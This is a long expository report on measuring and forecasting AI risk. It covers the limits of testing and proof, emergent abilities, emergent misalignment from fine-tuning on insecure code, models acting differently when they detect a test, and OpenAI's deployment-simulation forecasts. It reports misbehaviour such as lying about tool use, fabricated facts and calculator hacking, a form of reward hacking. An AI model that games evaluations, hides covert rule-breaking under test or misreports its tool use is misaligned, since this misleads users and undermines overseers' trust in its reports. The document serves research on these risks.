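The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the developer's 100,000 test conversations were 1,000 scripts run 100 times each. If the failure depends mainly on the script, the developer has run something closer to 1,000 tests than 100,000. The rule of three then cannot rule out up to 3 million failures in a billion conversations, instead of 30,000.

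Running a script repeatedly can reveal failures that a single run would miss, because a model's answers vary at random. Jones and colleagues found many queries that produced a harmful answer in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts, and they use these results to extrapolate to larger numbers of queries. But the developer can't learn from repeated runs how the model would respond to scripts that nobody wrote.

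Test results carry over reliably to real use only if both involve the same mix of conversations. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly between sites because people use it differently. For the chatbot, suppose 1 per cent of real conversations are in languages the testers left out. That is 10 million conversations in a billion, and the clean test record doesn't cover them. A trial with real users would help, but Jones and colleagues note that it would not capture changes over time.

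Some users also look for failures on purpose. A prompt that defeats the chatbot's safeguards might come up once in 10 million ordinary conversations, but after somebody posts it on a forum, thousands of people can use it the same evening. Ordinary software has attackers too, which is one reason security engineers don't rely on random testing. Evaluation awareness could also make the measured failure rate wrong, even if the test conversations perfectly copied real ones, because a model might behave differently when it detects a test.

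The model itself may also change. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make a program. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except by running the software for a long time afterwards. Strictly, a developer who retrains a chatbot to remove a failure therefore has to restart the count of conversations without a failure. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that assessors should treat the ways an AI system can fail as changing over time, because fine-tuning and new releases alter the model.

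The most important assumption for unlisted risks is that failures can be recognised. Counting failures requires a rule for what to count, which Jones and colleagues write as a function that takes an output and returns yes or no. In one of their tests, an answer about a dangerous chemical counted as useful to a criminal if it contained a particular keyword. That is a sensible shortcut, but such a test would not detect the model harming the user in some other way.

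Suppose the developer checked its 100,000 conversations for leaked addresses and weapon recipes and found none, but in one conversation in fifty the chatbot encouraged the user to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The developer would have 2,000 examples in its own records and would still report zero failures. The limit of 30,000 applies only to leaked addresses and weapon recipes, so users could still expect bad advice about medicines in 20 million conversations.

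Running more tests would not have helped, because the developer already had plenty of examples of the problem and had not thought to look for them. Reading a few hundred of the conversations with an open mind would very likely have been more useful than running another million. If the developer kept the records, it can search them again once somebody thinks of the problem.

Even for a harm on the list, the checking may be poor. If an automatic checker catches only half of the leaked addresses, the limit doubles to 60,000. Butler and Finelli mention that testers have to decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. By 2011, when computing had become cheap, Littlewood and Strigini considered the trustworthiness of the checker one of the main remaining sources of doubt. Engineers can compare a flight-control program's output with a specification, but no specification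 covers what a chatbot should answer to everything a person might type. Some harms, such as the flood of plausible wrong answers on Stack Overflow, may also not be visible in any single conversation.

### Whether proof could take the place of testing

A mathematical proof could in principle cover every input at once, which testing can't. People sometimes object that a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 makes this impossible for AI.

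Rice's theorem states that, for any non-trivial behavioural property, no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. A property is behavioural if it depends on what a program does and not on how its code is written. For example, "prints the word BOOM for some input" is a behavioural property, while "has more than 100 lines" is not. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

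The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no general procedure can decide whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose somebody had a perfect BOOM checker and wanted to know whether some program *P* ever stops. They could write a new program that ignores its input, runs *P* without printing anything, and then prints BOOM. The new program prints BOOM exactly when *P* stops, so they could use the checker to find out whether *P* stops. This would work for any *P*, which Turing proved impossible, so there can be no perfect BOOM checker.

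The theorem also applies if the forbidden output is a user's address instead of BOOM. It rules out only a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, so it does not rule out a proof that a particular chatbot is safe. For example, anyone can prove that a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" never prints BOOM. A checker can also be allowed to answer "don't know", and a cautious developer can then refuse to release any program that the checker has not passed.

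Rice's theorem assumes programs with unlimited memory. A chatbot with a fixed limit on conversation length can receive only a finite number of inputs, so in principle someone could test them all. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens, far too many to test, and nobody understands the network well enough to find a shortcut. An agent that can write programs and run them without a time limit is closer to the case the theorem covers.

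People who want provable safety reply that engineers should choose designs they can prove things about. Kästner (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, argues this for a program's running time, which matters if the program has to apply a car's brakes. Nobody can guarantee a maximum running time on some processors, so Kästner would rather choose a predictable processor and prove a limit than rely on statistics for an unpredictable one. Wisakanto and colleagues also expect the most dependable assurances for AI to be provable, though they offer rough estimates for systems that lack such proofs.

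At present this would mean giving up a great deal, because the most capable models are large neural networks that nobody designed with proofs in mind. A more modest option is to prove something about a small part of the system. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety-critical functions into separate, simple subsystems. For example, a developer could route an agent's file operations through a short program that blocks deletions outside one folder. Engineers might be able to prove that this program works whatever commands the neural network sends. The British nuclear industry reasoned similarly. Its guidelines did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so in practice designers also had to include separate safety mechanisms.

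Proofs can also be wrong, or correct about a mathematical description that doesn't match the real machine. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no problem where proofs had done so yet. By 2011 the tools had improved, but Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting evidence on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

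Like testing, proof can miss risks nobody has listed, because somebody has to write down the property to be proved. A proof might guarantee that the short program never deletes a file outside its folder, but the program could still let the agent email all of those files to a stranger.

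## Laboratory experiments on surprising abilities and behaviour

A developer can only test for a property, or prove something about it, if somebody has thought of it first. To find out how often models have properties nobody expected, researchers have trained models under controlled conditions and compared the results with what they expected from smaller or earlier models. The researchers choose the data, the size of the model and the test, so they can't attribute a surprising result to the way people used the model.

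### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, is the easiest part of its progress to predict. If a model gives probability *p* to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The loss is zero if that probability is 1 and about 0.69 if it is 0.5. Averaged over a large body of text, the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase the model's size, data and computing power together. Researchers call this curve a scaling law.

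Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed out that particular abilities can improve much less regularly than average performance. One of their examples was GPT-3, an OpenAI model built in several sizes, measured in parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the 13-billion version and 80 per cent for the 175-billion version. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than a particular day. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model can do, so performance on it can change quickly while the average hardly moves.

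Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They collected dozens of examples in which models below a certain size did no better than guessing, while larger models did much better.

Even a model's developers can misjudge why it fails at a task. In a test called Word in Context, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google later achieved better-than-chance results with PaLM by scaling up to 540 billion parameters, without a major change of architecture.

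### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many such jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose the correct answer is 20 tokens long, and a model gets a mark only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the mark with probability *p*^20.

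| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens expected in 20 | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 67% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily down the table, while the number of perfect answers stays almost at zero at first and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens of a real answer are not independent, but their formula produces curves that look much like the published ones.

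A small test makes the leap look even sharper. The model in the top row gets about one answer in 87 completely right, so on a test of 50 questions it has a 56 per cent chance of scoring zero. A researcher could easily conclude that it lacks the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted wrong tokens instead of fully correct answers, the same answers produced smooth curves rather than jumps. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that over 92 per cent of the jumps other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave a mark only if the model assigned the highest probability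 to the right option.

Schaeffer and colleagues also made some image-processing networks appear to gain an ability suddenly, though such networks had not been known for this. They did it by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

### What survives the reply

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that some reported sudden abilities seem to result from the scoring method, but they did not claim that sudden abilities never occur. Their argument is also less reassuring for risk assessment than it may appear, for several reasons.

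The strict score is often the one people care about. A program for breaking into a computer either works or it doesn't, and a bank payment with one wrong digit in the account number won't reach the right person. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, make the same point about the measures that matter to policymakers. An underlying measure that improves smoothly helps forecasters somewhat, but only if they are already tracking it. Wei and colleagues found that the loss on six of their tasks improved while the scores were still at chance level, but they could not tell from this at what model size the scores would rise.

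Some jumps also remain when researchers use a smoother measure. Snell and colleagues found them on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, when they measured the probability a model gave to the right answer.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that chance can also affect whether an ability seems to appear suddenly. Training starts from random numbers, which depend on a "seed", and researchers usually train only one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained the same small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums fairly well and one that mostly failed. The likelihood of a model being in the successful group rose gradually with size. But a researcher who trained one model of each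 size could see either a sudden jump or a smooth improvement, depending on the seeds.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the strict score with a continuous one based on the loss. They also randomly reset part of a real language model with half a billion parameters 80 times, retrained it each time on a mixture of news and exam questions, and found a similar split. Some copies scored close to zero on the exam because they had not learned to answer in the required format, while others reached at least the 25 per cent that guessing would give. All copies of a model three times as large scored around that level or above.

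If this also happens in frontier models, even a developer that made no mistakes could forecast only the probability that its next model will be in one group or the other. Zhao and colleagues could not check this at full scale, because training a frontier model hundreds of times would be far too expensive. Their results suggest that chance matters mainly near the size at which an ability first becomes possible, and that much larger models acquire it reliably.

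Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside small language models for the cause of sudden new abilities. They used versions of the models saved at different points in training, with ten training runs for each model size, each using a different random seed. One task was to continue a repeated sequence, which requires a model to look back to the right place in the text. Models do this with attention, the part that determines which earlier tokens they use. They acquired the ability abruptly, at the same time as they learned where to look. The timing depended on the seed, and some of the smallest models never acquired the ability. When the researchers copied the attention patterns from just after the jump into the version from just before it, the earlier version gained most of the ability.

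This is good evidence that something in these models really changes suddenly. It is less useful as a warning, because the researchers needed the later model to know which patterns to copy. The models were also tiny, with at most 410 million parameters.

The dispute has narrowed since 2023 but is not over. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the suddenness of emergent abilities contested. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that well-chosen measures can remove some of the irregularity but not all of it. That seems the fairest reading of the evidence. Many of the early examples resulted partly from how abilities were scored, but forecasters who rely on smooth curves will still sometimes be wrong.

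### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Developers would like to know roughly when to expect an ability, whether or not it arrives suddenly. Snell and colleagues tried to predict this using only models that still scored at about chance level. They fine-tuned the models on examples of the task and found that these began to succeed at an earlier stage than models that were only given a prompt. The more examples they used, the earlier this happened.

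They described a model's score with the formula

score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*,

where *L* is the model's loss, *B* is roughly what guessing would achieve, *E* is the loss at which the score begins to rise, and *A* is how steeply it rises after that. A model whose loss is above *E* scores *B* however close it is to succeeding. Fine-tuning raises *E*, so weaker models can succeed. Snell and colleagues measured *E* for different numbers of examples, *D*, and fitted the curve

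*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^*α* + *C*.

They then extended the curve back to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt, which gave a prediction for models without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to models with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. The predictions were good on all four sets of questions. On two sets, they could predict the ability from models trained with about a quarter of the computing power it eventually needed, and on the other two with about half. This is real progress, but it gives only a short warning. By Wei and colleagues' figures, training the largest GPT-3 took about 13 times as much computing power as the 13-billion version, so a forecast that reaches four times ahead would not have covered the gap. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which reached 1,000 times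 ahead, but on tasks where the smaller models had already begun to improve.

They also predicted how large Meta's LLaMA 2 models would have to be to begin solving a difficult set of programming problems. The largest existing model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16 per cent of them. They predicted that success would begin at around 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but they had no model of that size to test this on.

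Forecasts can fail even when the smaller models have begun to improve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a smooth, predictable trend on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the rest, it jumped, got worse, went up and down, was too noisy or showed no trend. Jumps were only one of these irregularities, so the result doesn't mean that the other 61 per cent of abilities appear suddenly. Small changes in the set-up also affected the trend. On CommonsenseQA, one group's models improved steadily while another group's improved and then declined, though both had trained on some of the same data. Lourie and colleagues suggest that better techniques may make such forecasts more reliable.

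Some forecasting techniques have since improved. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a worked solution and measures how strongly it would have favoured each next token, since a model may favour the right steps before it can produce them unaided. Patel and colleagues used such measurements from early in a model's training to forecast its later scores, over an 18-fold increase in computing power, with about half the error of other methods.

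All of these methods require someone to name the task first. Snell and colleagues needed training examples of the task, and Patel and colleagues needed worked solutions. A developer worried about a model's ability to write malware could collect both and get a better estimate, which would help if the developer had misjudged a known risk. But developers cannot collect either for a task they have not thought of. Wei and colleagues made a similar point about prompting in 2022, writing that people probably did not know the full range of tasks that models could already do.

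### Emergent misalignment

Models can also surprise researchers by what they are inclined to do. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

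Betley and colleagues used control models to narrow down the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. In another version of the data, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a computer security class. This also largely prevented misalignment. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant, such as whether it is helping with a class or slipping flawed code to an unsuspecting user.

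The effect is also different from a jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safeguards. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse openly harmful requests while giving misaligned answers to broader questions. A developer that tested only whether a fine-tuned model still refused harmful requests could therefore miss the problem. Later researchers produced the effect in three other families of models, with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

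Intelligibberish's blog post *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) reports that researchers surveyed AI safety experts in advance and that the experts failed to predict the result. This is weak evidence because the account is second-hand. If it is accurate, the experts misjudged a possibility that the survey had raised. Without the survey, the possibility might not have occurred to them at all, although it had occurred to the researchers who wrote the survey.

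The same blog post summarises research suggesting a possible explanation, which is that training can more easily make a model harmful in general than harmful in only one area. The general solution has a lower loss on the training examples and is more robust to small disturbances. Roughly speaking, "be harmful" is a simpler rule to learn than "be harmful, but only about medicine".

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, came closer to a prediction. They recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question, before any harmful fine-tuning. From this they could partly predict how misaligned its answer to each question would be after the fine-tuning. A developer could use this to choose which questions to examine most closely, but it would still have to suspect the fine-tuning data and already have the test questions. Neither explanation would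 let it identify other training data with side effects that nobody has looked for.

### Why a test may understate a model

The experiments so far mostly concern what people expect of a model before they test it. But even when people test for a specific ability, the result can mislead them.

Weak elicitation is a common reason for missing an ability. Snell and colleagues found that models which scored at chance level with a prompt could do better after fine-tuning, sometimes on only a few hundred examples. They don't know whether the fine-tuning taught the models something new or brought out an ability that was already there. If the ability was already there, the original test missed it. If it was new, the test was accurate, but its result would still be falsely reassuring if users can fine-tune the model themselves.

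Better prompts can have a similar effect. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, improved results only in models of about 100 billion parameters or more. In smaller models it was no better than an ordinary prompt, so researchers who tried it only on those could have dismissed it. Wei and colleagues also list several prompting methods from 2022 that raised the performance of GPT-3, a family of models dating from 2020. Researchers testing GPT-3 in 2020 could not have used these methods, which did not yet exist.

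Tools that people add later can make a large difference for the same reason that strict scoring does. Suppose an agent is tested on a task with 20 steps and gets each one right with probability 0.90. It will finish the task about 12 per cent of the time and look unreliable. If somebody then connects a tool that detects every failed step and lets the agent try it once more, with the same chance of success, each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.10², or 0.99, and the same model finishes the task about 82 per cent of the time.

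Users also find surprising behaviour by trying inputs that testers did not. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on a fine-tuned version of GPT-3. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject, so the game gave them general access to the model. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, a policy article, describes an input that no tester could reasonably have been expected to try. When researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat the term "SolidGoldMagikarp", it replied with a definition of the word "distribute".

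Evaluation awareness is a different problem, because better prompts and tools do not necessarily reduce it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The score was the probability of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, against 0.92 for a group of people. Both the models and the people recognised tests more easily in agent tasks than in ordinary chats.

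A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted or behave differently because of it. But a later study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), found evidence that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, when they were aware of being tested, and that this awareness was part of the cause. In that case, a good result partly reflects the model's awareness of the test, and repeating the test would not correct for this. Good results can still be accurate, and the size of the effect probably varies a great deal between models and tests.

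### From a laboratory surprise to harm in use

Surprising abilities can be harmless, as GPT-3's sudden improvement at three-digit addition was. Ganguli and colleagues chose mostly harmless abilities as examples, and their warning that dangerous ones might appear in the same way was an inference. The inference is reasonable, because the explanations by Zhao and colleagues and by Baherwani and colleagues do not depend on whether an ability is harmless. But the experiments provide little evidence of how often a dangerous ability has taken a developer by surprise.

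The 20 per cent rate in Betley and colleagues' experiment applies to a model they had deliberately trained on bad examples, and to questions they had selected. It does not mean that 20 per cent of ordinary conversations with a fine-tuned model would go wrong. To estimate the harm, an assessor would have to know how many companies unknowingly fine-tune models on flawed material, how often their customers ask questions that bring out the problem, and how often someone acts on a bad answer before anyone notices. These correspond to the exposure, the event and the chance of avoiding harm in ISO/IEC's account of risk, and a laboratory experiment measures at most part of what an assessor needs to know about the event.

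Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment through experiment rather than through harm to a customer. Before their work, a developer that offered fine-tuning might well have had no entry for it in its risk register. Such a developer can now list the risk and test for it by asking each fine-tuned model questions unrelated to its training examples.

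## Forecasts of a model's behaviour checked against its use

A developer that has listed a risk still has to estimate how often it will occur among real users. If the developer writes the estimate down before release, somebody can later compare it with what happened. Weather forecasters have improved partly by checking their forecasts this way, and AI developers have begun to try it.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. A team at OpenAI instead used a new model to replay old conversations before releasing it.

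### Measuring how close a model is to failing

A tester who sends a model 1,000 prompts and sees no harmful answers can use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the failure rate, but learns little else. Jones and colleagues get more information from the same prompts by measuring how close each one came to producing a harmful answer.

They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the model's response to it shows a particular behaviour. For a query *x*,

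*p*(*x*) = *P*(*B*(*o*) = 1),

where *o* is a response sampled from the model, and *B*(*o*) is 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. If 3 out of 1,000 responses to a prompt explain how to make a poison, the prompt's elicitation probability is about 0.003.

Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of prompts is more likely to include a very bad one. Jones and colleagues therefore try to predict how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. Hydrologists similarly use a few decades of river levels to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood.

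Let *Q*ₚ(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. With 1,000 test queries, a developer can measure *Q*ₚ(100) and get a rough idea of *Q*ₚ(1,000), but *Q*ₚ(100,000) has to come from extrapolation. To make this easier, Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score,

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*),

which rises as *p* rises.

They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that for these scores it is the type called Gumbel. If so, the share of queries with a score above *ψ*, written *S*(*ψ*), follows a simple rule at high scores:

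ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*,

where *a* is negative because higher scores are rarer. Let *Q* be the score that one query in *n* exceeds. By definition *S*(*Q*) is 1/*n*, so

ln(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*.

Since ln(1/*n*) is the same as −ln *n*, this gives

*Q* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.

The paper's printed formula has ln *n* − *b* in the brackets, which appears to be a slip. The values of *a* and *b* come from fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score *Q* is then converted back into a probability with *Q*ₚ(*n*) = *e*^(−*e*^(−*Q*)).

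Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01 per cent, and one in 1,000 has one of at least 0.1 per cent. The line through these two points has *a* ≈ −8.0 and *b* ≈ −22.4, and gives the following forecasts.

| Number of prompts (*n*) | Elicitation probability that one prompt in *n* reaches | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | measured |
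| 10,000 | 0.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | forecast |

If users send 100,000 prompts of this type, the worst of them should produce the harmful answer about 2 per cent of the time. Someone who found that prompt and sent it 50 times would have about a 65 per cent chance of success. (With the sign of *b* as printed, the last forecast would be 99 per cent instead of 2.1, so the slip is presumably only in the printed formula.)

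Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one harmful answer if users send each of *n* queries once:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even if no single query is likely to produce one. For example, 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer will produce at least one about 86 per cent of the time.

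### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 chemical and biological topics, such as how to make chlorine gas, and had a model write 100,000 prompts on each, meant to get dangerous information out of Claude. They made forecasts from small sets of these prompts and checked them against much larger sets. In most tests, the behaviour they forecast was producing one particular harmful sentence, because its probability can be calculated without sampling thousands of responses.

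They compared their method with the simpler log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Over all the sizes they tried, it was that close 72 per cent of the time. Their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4, or a factor of about 250, for the log-normal method.

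Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, so for the average error to be a factor of 50, some of the others must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. These errors matter less than their size suggests because most of the probabilities were tiny. If the forecast probability is one in a billion and the true one is one in a million, the forecast is wrong by a factor of a thousand, but the prompt is still nearly useless to a criminal who tries it a few times.

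The direction of a forecast's error also matters for safety, because an underestimate can lead a developer to release a model that it should have held back. The Gumbel method underestimated the worst query 34 per cent of the time and the log-normal method 72 per cent. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the Gumbel method tends to overestimate, which is the safer error.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that was closer to what a criminal would experience. They sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a keyword from the correct instructions. Forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In some cases, no prompt in the small set worked more than half the time but one in the larger set did. The method predicted this in three out of four such cases.

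These results are encouraging, but the "deployment" was simulated with more prompts from the same source and involved no customers. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users start asking different things. They extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, whereas going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones means a factor of a million. The models were Claude 3 and 3.5, which date from 2024 and are old by the field's standards.

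The method helps with misjudged risks, since a developer can use it to learn that a failure never seen in testing will probably occur after release. But somebody has to name the behaviour first, so the method does not help with unlisted risks.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, starts from what users have actually asked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

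1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the model currently in use, remove the details that identify users, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add anything important to the list of tracked misbehaviours and use an AI grader with fixed instructions to count each kind. Its frequency in the simulation is the forecast for the release.
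5. After release, audit and grade real conversations with the new model in the same way, and compare the results with the forecast.

For example, a tenant might have asked ChatGPT in January to explain a clause in a tenancy agreement and received an answer from GPT-5.2. In March, before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI could have given the same message to the new model and graded its reply, which the tenant would never see. The simulation stops after that one reply, so it cannot show how the tenant would have responded. Williams and colleagues report that, in early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

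The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The sample included only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and other companies' products built on the models, so the results may not apply to these.

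Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Some were forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and others were misaligned actions, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to be working in the background. GPT-5 Thinking graded both the forecasts and the outcomes, so a close match between them does not show that the grades were right. If it missed half of all invented tool results both before and after release, the forecast would look excellent even though both figures were too low.

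### What the forecasts got right and wrong

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues preregistered their predictions, recording them and how they would be scored before looking at the results. They predicted that simulation would forecast rates better than either assuming no change from the previous model or using OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts" test, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. They also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003 per cent of cases.

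OpenAI registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, the team improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore produced the final forecasts without seeing the results, but not entirely before the release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

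Simulation was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Over the three releases, the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 per cent) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54 per cent). For GPT-5.4 alone, simulation was right in all four cases and the challenging prompts in two.

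These are small numbers, and extremism accounts for much of the gap. The challenging prompts produced no extremist content from any of the models, so they predicted no change each time, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 cases out of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7, a smaller gap than 92% against 54%. The failure on extremism is still a real weakness, because prompts that never produce extremist content can't reveal a change in how often models produce it.

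Predicting the rates themselves was harder. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast *p* against the number of failures *K* found in *N* real replies, using

loss = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)]/*N*.

The loss is lower when the forecast gave the observed number of failures a higher probability. Simulation had a lower loss than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The *p*-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to simulation would occur about two-thirds of the time. The result therefore did not support the main hypothesis.

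A few of the categories show how mixed the results were:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

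The forecast for lying about tools was a success, because assuming no change would have missed a threefold rise. For fabricated facts, the forecast was less than half the previous rate, but the actual rate rose.

Williams and colleagues explain that the assumption of no change is hard to beat because many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. But that assumption misses every large change. Simulation came closer than it to the actual rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. This is a fair defence of the method, since a developer most needs warning of large changes. But the developer only finds out after release which categories changed that much, so it can't decide beforehand to trust the simulation only for them.

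Simulation predicted rates better than the challenging prompts did (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. They also corrected a copying mistake that had made simulation look better against a baseline that assumed no change. Both corrections worked against their method, which is a reason to trust their account.

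OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases, equivalent to forecasting 15 cases per 100,000 when the true rate is 10. But the largest errors were roughly ten times as big, and OpenAI acknowledges that even occasional errors of this size make the method less trustworthy for release decisions. A developer that sees an alarming forecast has to consider whether the problem is in the model or in the simulation.

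### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a behaviour that OpenAI had not been tracking. The model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. A user who asked for the total cost of a holiday might think the model had looked something up when it had only added some numbers. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what its trainers wanted.

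By the definition used here, calculator hacking was an unlisted risk when OpenAI released GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues later simulated that release using conversations with GPT-5, their automated audit found the behaviour. OpenAI could therefore have known about it before the release if it had been using this method. The method only required giving the new model ordinary messages and looking carefully at what it did, so nobody had to think of the behaviour in advance.

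This is good evidence that simulation can find an unlisted risk, but it is a single case, and the researchers already knew what the audit should find. Calculator hacking was also fairly common and probably did little harm to most users, so the case is weak evidence of how well the audit would recognise something rarer and more dangerous.

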